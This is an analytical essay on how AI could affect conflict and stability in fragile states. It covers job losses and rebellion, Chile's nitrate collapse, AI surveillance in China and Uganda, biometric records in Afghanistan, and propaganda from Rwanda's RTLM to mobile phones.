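Studies of prices and factory closures cannot fully separate the effect of wages from everything else that changes when a local economy declines. A field experiment in Liberia tested the opportunity cost argument more directly by giving some men better peaceful work. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) evaluated a programme that offered farm training, counselling, and supplies to start farming to former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations.

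Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer earned more from farming and spent less time on illegal work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. The men who changed most were those who had not received their supplies but expected a cash payment later. Training without supplies or money seemed to achieve little.

This suggests that people weigh fighting against the future they expect as well as today's wage. A man who expects a payment next year has a reason to stay out of trouble until then. If AI makes an entire career seem hopeless, it could remove this kind of restraint even before anyone loses a job. But former fighters already know how to fight and whom to contact for work as mercenaries, so other unemployed men would probably respond less strongly.

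Some evidence contradicts the opportunity cost argument. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), the economist Eli Berman and three colleagues found that areas of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with higher unemployment did not have more attacks on government forces and, if anything, had fewer. One possible reason is that checkpoints and curfews prevent attacks but also destroy jobs. Another is that when people need money, rebels can recruit fighters more easily, but the government can also buy information about the rebels more cheaply.

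### How a new technology destroyed Chile's main export

No country has yet lost its main export to AI, but Chile lost its main export to an earlier technology. Its experience is useful because the loss affected jobs, public revenue and politics at once.

Chile's northern desert contained large deposits of nitrate, a source of nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives. 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America* reports that Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used worldwide in the 1890s. Export taxes on nitrate provided roughly half of the government's revenue in the decades before the First World War. Miners earned their wages in the north, but *From Boom to Bust* (Rodriguez Morales, 2026) finds that a disproportionate share of the tax revenue and commercial profits went to Santiago and Valparaíso, in central Chile.

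In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and BASF opened the first large factory four years later. Germany built more factories when Britain's wartime blockade cut it off from Chilean nitrate, and after the war it did not return as a major customer. *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* therefore dates the end of the industry's growth to a crisis in 1919–22, several years before the Great Depression. Chile had time to prepare but instead borrowed heavily abroad in the 1920s, which allowed the government to keep spending.

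The final collapse was much faster. According to Rodriguez Morales, a synthetic product that could fully replace Chilean nitrate went on sale in 1928, and the Depression ruined the industry in 1931. Prices fell by more than 90 percent, over 200 nitrate works closed, and employment in the industry fell from about 60,000 to under 10,000. Wikipedia's *Great Depression in Chile* reports that Chile's total exports fell from $279 million in 1929 to $35 million in 1932, while output fell by a third. Foreign loans also dried up, so the government could not borrow to replace the lost taxes.

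Chile's political order broke down within months. In July 1931, students occupied university buildings, and doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike against Carlos Ibáñez, an army officer who had ruled with dictatorial powers. He resigned on 26 July. In September, sailors took over much of the navy after the government cut their pay. In June 1932, a coup established a "Socialist Republic" that lasted about three months.

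State revenue explains this sequence better than opportunity cost does. The government no longer had the money to pay sailors and keep the middle class on its side. Tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs, but they had no large rebel army to join, and many moved south in search of work. The crisis brought several changes of government and some bloodshed, but no civil war.

Synthetic nitrate was only part of the cause. The Depression also cut the price of copper, Chile's other main export, and would have caused a severe crisis even without the new technology. The combination was worse than either shock alone, because losing the nitrate industry for good left Chile with less to export when the world economy recovered.

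### What let Chile recover

Chileans elected a new president in late 1932, and elected governments then ruled the country for four decades. The economy recovered over the 1930s as copper exports revived and local factories began making goods that Chile had imported. The country had also stopped paying its foreign debts in 1931, which saved scarce foreign currency.

The state played a large part too. In 1934 it created a corporation to sell all of Chile's nitrate and took a quarter of the profits for the treasury. *El ministerio de Gustavo Ross y la configuración del Estado nacional desarrollista* (Rosenblitt Berdichesky, 1996) describes how the finance minister, Gustavo Ross, used temporary, pragmatic measures to stimulate different industries. Later governments used the same tools to manage the economy much more actively.

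Few of today's most fragile states have all these advantages. Somalia has no second export like copper and could not easily run a national sales corporation in areas controlled by Al-Shabaab. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has copper but also many armed groups, so higher mineral prices could fund more fighting as well as recovery. Ukraine most resembles Chile, with varied exports and a state that can still collect taxes, though it must spend much of its revenue on the war.

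Poor countries today have some help that Chile lacked. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and families can receive money from relatives abroad. The likely loss is also much smaller, since even Ukraine depends far less on outsourced work than Chile did on nitrate.

### Unemployed graduates and protest

Students and professionals, rather than the miners who had lost their livelihoods, brought down Chile's president. This matters for AI, which threatens office jobs in cities more than farm work.

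Graduates who cannot find suitable work are more likely to protest. The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor used surveys from many countries in *"The People Want the Fall of the Regime"* (2014) and found that educated people who earned less than expected for their background were especially likely to protest. Leaders were also more likely to lose office in countries where education was rising but the economy was weak. These are correlations, and people who protest may also find it harder to get good jobs.

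Youth-led protests have since brought down several governments:

- **Bangladesh, 2024:** Students protested against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of people who fought for independence in 1971. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces.
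- **Nepal, 2025:** A ban on social media set off protests against corruption, and the prime minister resigned in September after police shot demonstrators. More than 70 people died.
- **Madagascar, 2025:** Protests over water and electricity cuts spread to wider complaints about the government. In October an army unit sided with the protesters, and its commander took power.

Other governments survived. In 2024, Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill after young people stormed parliament, but he stayed in office. In 2025, Morocco's government responded to protests by promising to spend more on health and education.

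AI did not cause any of these protests, and unemployment was only one of several complaints. But the protests indicate what a loss of graduate jobs might lead to. None had turned into a civil war by late 2026, and Bangladesh and Nepal held elections early that year. Most of the deaths resulted from how the security forces responded, not from organised rebellion.

The protest in Bangladesh is the most relevant to AI because it began as a dispute over who would get office jobs. If AI reduces hiring in banks and call centres, government jobs will become more valuable, since governments are slow to replace staff with AI. Students may then fight harder over exams, quotas and patronage. In countries where one ethnic group dominates the civil service, that competition could easily become an ethnic dispute.

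Graduates are more likely to protest than to join a rebellion. They can often find other work or try to emigrate, and guerrilla groups have little use for clerical skills. But armed groups do want some educated recruits. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2012) studied Palestinian suicide attackers and found that when unemployment was high, militant organisations recruited better-educated attackers and sent them against more important targets. Unemployed graduates could therefore make an existing armed group more dangerous even if few of them join.

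### Applying the evidence to AI

The table shows which explanation fits each of the main AI shocks and how similar each shock is to those researchers have studied.

| AI shock | Main explanation | Likely effect | Similar to past shocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates lose outsourced work | Opportunity cost | More protest, little new rebellion | Only partly |
| Robots replace factory workers | Opportunity cost | More crime where gangs already recruit | Yes, if the workers are young men |
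| Demand for AI hardware raises mineral prices | Rapacity | More fighting around mines | Yes |
| The government loses tax or aid money | State revenue | Mutinies, coups or weaker control of territory | Yes, but the evidence is limited |
| AI advice raises small farmers' incomes | Opportunity cost | Less fighting in farming areas | Yes, if the gains are large enough |

Higher mineral prices may be the most dangerous of these shocks, even though they would also make the country richer by raising export earnings. Bazzi's slides describe research on about 700 mines, which found that changes in mineral prices explained 13 to 21 percent of average violence in sub-Saharan Africa from 1997 to 2010.

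The Mexican results allow a rough estimate for job losses. Suppose the 20,000 outsourcing jobs lost in the invented country were all in a capital with 800,000 non-farm workers. That is 2.5 percent of those workers, half the typical Mexican job loss. Dell and colleagues estimated that a typical loss among workers other than young men with little schooling led to about 4.9 more murders per 100,000 people, so the capital would have about 2.4 more per 100,000. That is roughly 50 more murders a year in a city of two million. If the city had no organised crime, the Mexican evidence suggests that the increase would be close to zero.

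Even 50 is probably too high, because many of the workers at risk are women, who rarely join armed groups or drug gangs. Women hold a large share of clerical jobs and most of the sewing jobs in Bangladesh's clothing factories. Their families would still suffer if they lost this work, and some of their brothers and sons might become easier to recruit.

Lost export earnings could also cause unrest if they weaken the currency and so raise food prices. *Food fights*, an International Growth Centre summary of research on Africa, reports that higher world food prices reduce large-scale conflict in farming areas but increase it in cities. Farmers earn more from their crops, while people in cities pay more for food. Losing a call-centre industry might therefore cause more unrest among the city's poor, who never worked in it, than among its former staff.

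In the Colombian model, fighting increases when wages fall relative to total income. AI could lower wages relative to the profits of those who own the technology. But unlike oil profits, most of those profits will go to companies in the United States and China, where militias in fragile states can't steal them. A fragile state's own lootable income might not rise at all. If local wages and local profits fall by the same proportion, the model predicts more poverty but no increase in fighting.

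Most of the past shocks were also temporary. A coffee farmer can hope prices will recover, but a translator may rightly expect the work never to come back. The Liberian trial suggests that losing hope of future income makes illegal work more attractive, so a permanent loss could cause more violence than a temporary one of the same size. But people who know their occupation is disappearing also have more reason to learn another or move away, as Chile's miners did. No study has yet followed workers displaced by AI in a fragile state long enough to find out how they respond.

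## AI surveillance and the power of weak governments

A government that fears unrest can try to identify organisers before protests begin. AI makes this much cheaper, and could keep in power repressive governments that would otherwise have fallen. Research on China suggests that AI helps police suppress unrest. But China's state is strong, and many fragile states lack the electricity, technicians and police to use the same tools as effectively.

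### Two kinds of state power

In a 1984 essay, *The Autonomous Power of the State*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the ability of rulers to act without negotiating with anyone, for example by jailing a critic or seizing a house. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions across the whole territory, for example by taxing incomes or vaccinating children.

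Sweden's government has little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. Many rulers of fragile states have the reverse. They can have a journalist arrested in the capital within an hour, but they can't get textbooks to a village 300 kilometres away.

Surveillance tools such as face databases mostly add to a government's despotic power, rather than its ability to provide services such as roads and schools. Some records help with both, though. A government can use a good population register to pay pensions or to find dissidents, and it can switch from one use to the other without buying anything new.

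### What AI makes cheaper

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous number of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants, together one for every 59 people. At that rate, Uganda would need almost 800,000.

AI can search thousands of hours of video for one face or number plate. It can also transcribe phone calls and rank messages, so that officers read only the few that look important. A government therefore needs fewer people to carry out surveillance, and fewer whose loyalty it has to buy. It also relies less on informants, who may take bribes or protect their relatives. However, the remaining technicians become more powerful, because a handful of them can disable the system or use it against the government.

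Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), an opinion article, argues that software in Africa increasingly does the work of informants and secret police. The claim that this will stabilise fragile governments depends on four premises:

1. AI lets a government with few officials watch many people.
2. Watching them reveals who is organising against the government.
3. The police or army can act on this information quickly and accurately.
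4. Preventing unrest makes the state less likely to break down.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI suppresses unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched government contracts for facial recognition with 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It compared prefectures, large administrative areas that usually include a city and its surroundings.

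When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

This makes it hard to tell whether AI works, because the places with the most police AI are also the places with the most trouble. The researchers got around this by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people also protest in a particular prefecture. If AI works, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it where the police already have more AI. Their main estimate is approximately

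effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is the prefecture's stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. With an average stock the effect is 0.92, and with a stock one standard deviation higher it is 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought many high-resolution cameras as well as AI, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

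AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought did not reduce unrest either, so the result probably isn't only due to some places being richer or better run. A year after police bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This supports the idea that AI lets governments carry out surveillance with fewer people.

The size of the effect is uncertain, as the margin of error on the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The data come from news reports, so if cities with more police AI were better at keeping protests out of the news, AI would look more effective than it was. The researchers got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole effect. They also caution that AI is not the main source of China's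 political stability.

### Who buys the technology

In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, counted 75 countries that used AI surveillance. That count is now dated. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) started from his sources and found 1,636 import deals across 136 countries between 2008 and 2021, though it also counted sales to private companies.

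China was the largest exporter of surveillance AI, and the United States was second. Relative to its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this pattern. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, autocracies and weak democracies were also roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. They did not buy more in the years just before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest led to the purchases.

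It is much less clear whether the technology kept these governments in power. Among countries that bought an above-average amount during unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. This gap could be due to chance. If the six transitions had been spread at random across the 44 countries, the first group would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time. Governments that buy surveillance AI in a crisis also tend to buy weapons and interfere with elections, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The study covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves out countries such as Somalia and South Sudan.

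In March 2026 the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a newer study of 11 countries across Africa, from Algeria and Egypt in the north to Zambia and Zimbabwe in the south. The others are Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda, Nigeria, Senegal, Mozambique and Mauritius. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that these governments have spent at least $2 billion on camera networks with facial recognition or number-plate readers, mostly bought from Chinese companies. The real total is higher, because there were no figures for two countries and those for the other nine were incomplete.

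Buyers outside the study include Guinea, which signed a $56 million agreement in March 2026, according to ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command. Chinese banks often lend the money on condition that the government buys Chinese equipment. A government short of cash can therefore get a system quickly, but it then depends on foreign suppliers for repairs and upgrades.

The spending figures are rough. Kenya is third on the new list with $219 million, but an earlier study by the Institute of Development Studies found that Zambia, which is also on the list, had spent more than $250 million.

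Some of the large totals also amount to little per person. Nigeria has spent the most, over $470 million, but that is only about $2 per person. Mauritius, a small and stable island state, has spent $456 million, or roughly $350 per person. Nigeria has bought enough surveillance technology to watch parts of its main cities but nowhere near enough to watch the countryside, where most of its insurgents are.

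### Uganda's cameras

Police in Uganda, which is on the OECD's list of fragile contexts, bought a $126 million camera system with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. Police promised that the system would reduce violent crime, while opposition leaders feared that the government would use the footage against demonstrators.

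The fears had some basis. In November 2020, two months before an election, police arrested the opposition candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, the musician known as Bobi Wine. Security forces killed 54 people in the protests that followed, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021). New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters* quotes a police spokesman saying that detectives were using cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition to identify protesters and looters. Police had arrested 836 people by then, but did not say how many they had found with the technology. The system may have helped police find people afterwards, but it did not prevent the protests or make the response less deadly.

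Keeping the cameras working has been difficult. Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question* reports that a parliamentary committee found widespread malfunctions, which would cost 187 billion shillings (about $50 million) to fix. An anonymous source in the article said that many cameras in Kampala lacked memory cards, so their footage was lost when the power failed. The source also said that one police region had a single technician for more than 600 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

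The government describes the system more favorably. Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network* (2025) quotes a minister who put the system's performance at 85 to 95 percent and said police had used its footage to investigate 6,688 cases. Uganda has about 5,700 police cameras, so that is little more than one case per camera since 2018. Even if the minister was right about performance, the network is tiny by Chinese standards. The average Chinese prefecture in the facial recognition study bought that many cameras every eight months.

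Corruption is another obstacle. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* reports that in May 2026 President Yoweri Museveni sent three senior officials on leave over allegations that ministry officials had demanded kickbacks from the company that maintains the cameras. The company had taken over from Huawei after the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019. Buying software doesn't solve the problem of disloyal officials if the government can't reliably pay the company that repairs its cameras.

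Information is also of little use without officers to act on it. The police have over 23,000 fewer officers than they need, according to Sanyu FM's *Auditor General Raises Concern Over Police Manpower Deficit*. AI might ease the shortage by replacing some patrols, as it seems to have done in China, but officers would still have to make arrests.

Uganda's government still relies heavily on open coercion and has not replaced it with surveillance. In June 2026, at least six media outlets had to close and the head of the army ordered the arrest of scores of activists, according to Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026).

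Surveillance in Uganda can still harm people and be useful to the government. Wairagala Wakabi, co-editor of the 11-country study, says in CIVICUS's *AI* (2026) that the Ugandan and Zimbabwean governments use facial recognition to identify critics even after protests have ended, and that people stay away from protests as a result. A broken camera can also deter people, since passers-by don't know it is broken.

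Hacking phones may also be more useful to a weak government than watching streets. In *Uganda President in the CCTV control room*, the journalist Frank Kisakye describes a campaign group's allegation that Huawei staff helped the government read Bobi Wine's private messages in 2018. Huawei has denied similar reports. Hacking the phones of a few dozen opposition leaders doesn't require fibre-optic cable or thousands of working cameras, and AI can now help a small team sort through what it collects. Uganda's troubles with its cameras are therefore good evidence that camera networks are ineffective in weak states, but poor evidence about how well phone hacking works there.

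### When the software picks the wrong person

Facial recognition makes more mistakes when it searches for a few people in a large crowd. Suppose a city's cameras scan 500,000 people a day, 100 of whom are on a list of wanted activists, and the software recognises 90 of the 100. The number of people it wrongly flags depends on its rate of false matches.

| Chance of a false match | Activists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
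|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 500 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 5 | 5% |

The accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the software, but also on dust, darkness and the age of the photographs. A careful police force would check each alert before arresting anyone, while an overstretched one might arrest everyone the system flags or ignore the alerts.

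Arresting or attacking the wrong people can create new opponents. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín studied American bombing in the Vietnam War. American planners used a computer to turn answers to 169 questions into a security grade for each hamlet, and hamlets with worse grades were more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubín compared hamlets just above and just below the computer's rounding thresholds and found that bombing increased communist insurgent activity.

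Indiscriminate violence does not always backfire, though. In a 2009 study of Chechnya, the political scientist Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in villages that Russian artillery had shelled, compared with similar villages it had not. Victims may be too frightened to fight, or may blame the rebels. False arrests are also much milder than shelling. Mistakes by a surveillance system are most likely to strengthen a rebellion where a nearby armed group can protect people who join it.

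More accurate surveillance could reduce violence against bystanders. A government that knows which five people organised a protest has less reason to shoot into the crowd. But the five organisers would be worse off, and the government might use the same knowledge to crush a peaceful movement with little political backlash.

### The records left in Afghanistan

Surveillance systems can outlast the governments that build them. During the war in Afghanistan, American forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from millions of people. They wanted to identify insurgents and to prevent fraud in elections and payrolls.

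The army and police payroll is the most troubling example because it had a good purpose. Commanders had been claiming pay for soldiers who did not exist, and a payroll tied to fingerprints made this harder. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the system held about half a million records. Each could contain at least 40 pieces of information about a soldier or police officer, including the names of relatives and of the two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit.

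The danger that the Taliban would use biometric technology against Afghan forces was clear years before the government fell. In 2016, Afghan officials said that Taliban fighters had stopped buses in Kunduz province, used a fingerprint scanner to look for members of the security forces, and killed several of them. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they also seized scanners and at least some of the government's databases.

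How much harm the records did is uncertain. Former officials and soldiers have described Taliban members checking their fingerprints or irises. The United Nations recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by mid-2023, despite an amnesty the Taliban had announced. But the Taliban could also identify people from paper files or through their neighbours, and nobody knows how many of the victims they found with biometrics. Unlike other records, biometric ones are almost impossible to escape, because a former soldier's irises still identify him after he burns his uniform and moves to another city.

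Myanmar's elected government made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In December 2020 it switched on several hundred Huawei cameras in the capital, and the army took them over when it seized power less than two months later. The cameras did not prevent mass protests or the armed resistance that later drove the army out of large parts of the country.

The risk of a hostile successor is easy to underestimate. If a government has a 5 percent chance of losing power to its enemies each year, it has a 64 percent chance of losing power to them within 20 years. A fragile state that collects sensitive records for a generation should therefore expect a hostile successor to read them.

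### Citizens watching the government in Ukraine

The same technology can help people watch their government. Ukraine publishes most of its public contracts in an online system called Prozorro. In 2016 the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine launched DOZORRO, a website where companies and citizens can report suspicious tenders.

Two years later the group added AI. About 20 procurement experts judged whether some 3,500 tenders looked corrupt, and the software learned from their answers. According to Transparency International Ukraine, it found 26 percent more unjustified winners than the previous method, 37 percent more unfair disqualifications, and almost four times as many cases of apparent collusion between bidders. Software that keeps learning from new cases is also harder to evade than fixed warning signs, such as a tender just below the legal limit for extra checks,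 which dishonest officials can easily learn and avoid.

DOZORRO adds to infrastructural power because a government that wastes less money can provide more. But the software, like a camera, only raises an alarm. Volunteers then have to examine the tender and complain to the buyer, auditors or police, and somebody has to respond.

DOZORRO also depends on the government publishing its contracts. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine understandably kept much of its military purchasing secret. In January 2023 a journalist, rather than an algorithm, revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to buy eggs for soldiers at more than twice the shop price. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament made the ministry publish more of its prices. In July 2025 parliament voted to weaken the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, but reversed the decision nine days later after street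 protests. A fragile state without open contracts, a free press or freedom to protest could gain very little from copying DOZORRO's software.

### Does surveillance remove fragility or hide it?

Even if surveillance prevents protests, it may not make the state any safer. In most autocracies the greater danger to the ruler comes from soldiers, and street cameras reveal little about conversations in an officers' mess. Monitoring officers' phones would reveal more, but the ruler then has to trust whoever does the monitoring. The Stasi watched East Germans more closely than almost any government had watched its people before, but it could not save the regime in 1989.

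Surveillance can also leave rulers knowing less about what people want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that East Europeans had hidden their opposition so well that the revolutions of 1989 surprised even the dissidents. People who know the police are watching have more reason to hide their opposition. But AI that reads private messages may reveal what people say when they think nobody is listening, so a ruler with access to citizens' phones could be better informed than the communist governments were.

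A ruler could use surveillance to learn what makes people angry and fix it, but the evidence from China is discouraging. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that local governments with digital surveillance spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. A government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

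Under the formula for a country that amplifies shocks, a shock of size s costs s + 0.5s² percent of a year's output, so suppressing protests can make things worse. Suppose such a country has a new grievance of size 1 every year for eight years. If people protest each time and the government responds, each protest costs 1.5 percent, or 12 percent in total. If surveillance prevents every protest and the grievances build up into one crisis of size 8, the crisis costs 40 percent. If half of the grievances fade on their own, the crisis is of size 4 and costs 12 percent, the same as the protests. Suppression therefore leaves this country better off only if more than half of the grievances fade.

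Anger over a bad harvest or a temporary rise in food prices may well fade that much, but anger over permanent job losses, or over schools and clinics that get worse every year, probably won't. A ruler may still choose surveillance because it offers eight quiet years in office and may leave the crisis to a successor.

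## Influence operations where trust is low

Besides watching its citizens, a government can try to change what they believe. Rebels, foreign states and people who earn money from clicks can do the same, and generative AI makes this much cheaper for all of them. Propaganda has helped cause mass violence in fragile states before, most terribly in Rwanda. But the AI-made campaigns researchers have documented in these countries have mostly been crude, and no one has reliably measured whether they changed what anyone did.

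### Falsehoods, campaigns and feeds

The word "disinformation" covers several different problems. False content is any untrue or fabricated material, regardless of who made it or why. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed campaign, but it can use true stories, for example by publicising only one ethnic group's crimes. A recommendation system is the software that Facebook or TikTok uses to choose what each user sees. It can spread divisive material that nobody planned as propaganda, because angry people comment and share more.

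| Problem | What generative AI adds | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Realistic pictures, voices and video at little cost | Whether people trust the source |
| Influence operations | More posts, in more languages, and replies to individuals | The need for accounts and an audience |
| Recommendation systems | More material to choose from | The rules for choosing it |

Suppose a campaign pays someone $10 a day to write 50 comments. An AI model that costs $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) could write more than 60,000 comments for the same money. The campaign would still need accounts that the platforms don't delete and followers who read the comments, so its reach would grow much less than its output.

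AI also reduces the need for local writers. A foreign government once had to hire Hausa or Amharic speakers, who might expose the operation. The best models now write both languages fairly well, though they do worse in languages with little text online. Cloned voices may matter more than text in countries where many adults cannot read.

Recommendation systems are the hardest of these problems to study, because the companies that run them share little of their data. One experiment in Bosnia is a reason to be cautious about blaming them. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), the political scientist Nejla Asimović and three colleagues had some Facebook users deactivate their accounts around the anniversary of the Srebrenica massacre. Those users came away with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than people who stayed on Facebook, probably because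 many of them met few people from those groups in daily life.

### When real evidence looks fake

Fabricated videos make real ones easier to deny. Suppose 100 videos of atrocities circulate during a war and 90 of them are real. A viewer who can't tell which are real can still reasonably believe most of what they see. If 170 AI-generated fakes also circulate, only a third of the videos are real, and the same viewer has good reason to doubt every one.

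President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in late 2018 and then appeared, looking stiff, in a New Year's video. Some opponents called the video a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, although convincing fakes were not yet common. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, and their leader said the speech had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Experts who examined the video found no good evidence of manipulation. Bongo was ill, so the rumour was at most a small part of the cause of the coup attempt.

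Politicians can exploit this kind of doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When people had read about a true scandal, politicians who falsely dismissed it as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing. The lie did little when people had seen a video. This difference may not last, since the experiments took place before anyone could generate realistic video from a text prompt.

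After the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, AI-generated pictures of victims circulated alongside genuine footage, some of it filmed by RSF fighters as they killed people. An RSF commander called reports of the killings exaggerated. Many people who shared the fake pictures probably meant to help the victims, but every fake that fact-checkers exposed made such denials easier.

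### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda provides the best evidence that propaganda can cause killing. In 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized the government organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a radio station their allies had founded, broadcast calls to exterminate the Tutsi.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused. Hills block radio signals, so some villages could receive RTLM while similar villages could not. He compared how many people were later prosecuted for violence in the two groups. When a village's radio coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 percent more people took part. Another station, which did not call for killing, had no such effect, so RTLM's message, rather than radio itself, seems to have caused the increase.

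In total, he attributes about 51,000 of the 509,000 prosecuted participants to RTLM. They include roughly 22,000 of the 77,000 people in organised militias (29 percent), but only 7 percent of those who acted outside them. Of those 22,000, about 6,000 joined because of coverage in their own village and 16,000 because of coverage in neighbouring ones. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

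These numbers depend on assuming that good reception meant more listening. Critics object that researchers can't be confident of this without detailed data on listening habits. If villages with good reception listened no more than others, something else about the terrain, such as easier access for militias, might explain the result. The other station had no effect, which counts against this objection but does not fully answer it.

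RTLM also spoke for people in power, which most AI propaganda does not. Along with lies about the Tutsi, it told listeners, accurately, that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property. An anonymous account can easily repeat the lies, but it can't promise impunity. AI propaganda would be most dangerous if used by a government, army or militia that can make that promise.

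For each person the station drew directly into a militia, nearly three more joined in neighbouring villages. That made Rwanda very sensitive to propaganda, but a fixed multiplier is not amplification in the strict sense.

### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Radio carries one message to many people, while phones let people organise among themselves. Two well-known studies of phones and violence reached opposite results.

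In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across and tested whether squares with mobile coverage in 2007 were more likely to have deadly organised violence in 2008, after accounting for population, income, mountains and past conflict. In an otherwise average square, coverage raised the chance of violence from about 1 percent to 1.5 percent. In models that allowed for differences between countries, the increase was one to three percentage points. They argue that phones help rebels coordinate attacks and check that members do their share.

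Phone companies might also have built towers in places that were already more or less violent. To account for this, Pierskalla and Hollenbach used differences in the quality of countries' regulation, which affects phone coverage but, they argue, not fighting in a particular place. They estimated an effect of 18 to 29 percentage points, which is too large to believe when only 3.3 percent of all squares had any violence. The finding that phones increased violence is more credible than any estimate of the size of the increase.

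*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015) found that the growth of Iraq's phone network from 2004 to 2009 reduced violence. When a new tower brought coverage to an area for the first time, attacks there fell by about 40 percent of their average level. Towers that only added capacity where phones already worked had no such effect on roadside bombs. The drop in attacks is surprising because insurgents used phones to set off bombs, spared the network when they attacked water and electricity, and threatened companies that were slow to build towers.

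Shapiro and Weidmann think that phones helped the other side more. Civilians could report insurgents without anyone seeing them meet a soldier, and American and Iraqi forces could track insurgents' calls. In Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, a simple formula expresses the government's chance of controlling an area as

p = γ(i + e)

where i is the information civilians share, e is what the government learns by other means, such as intercepting calls, and γ is its ability to act on what it knows. Suppose phones raise i + e from 0.2 to 0.6. If γ is 0.9, the government's chance of control rises from 18 to 54 percent. If γ is 0.1, it rises from 2 to 6 percent, while the rebels still get all the benefits of better coordination.

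The American army gave Iraq a very high γ, whereas many African governments cannot send a patrol when someone calls, so both studies can be right. Shapiro and Siegel warn that their full model does not suit wars against very weak states, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the African case illustrates the reasoning but is not a prediction.

The studies also measured different things. The African one recorded whether a square had any deadly violence, and the Iraqi one counted attacks in a country already at war. Phones could both help new violence start and make existing violence less intense. Some of the African result may also come from better reporting, since news of a killing travels more easily from a place with phones. Shapiro and Weidmann calculate that this bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result, but conclude that the true effect is probably well below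 the estimate.

AI that translates messages or plans logistics would help people coordinate, so it is closer to phones than to radio. It should therefore favour rebels where the state can't act on information and the state where it can.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The share of people in Myanmar with internet access rose from less than 1 percent in 2011 to about 44 percent in 2020, according to Abungu and colleagues. Most of them used the internet mainly through Facebook. In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

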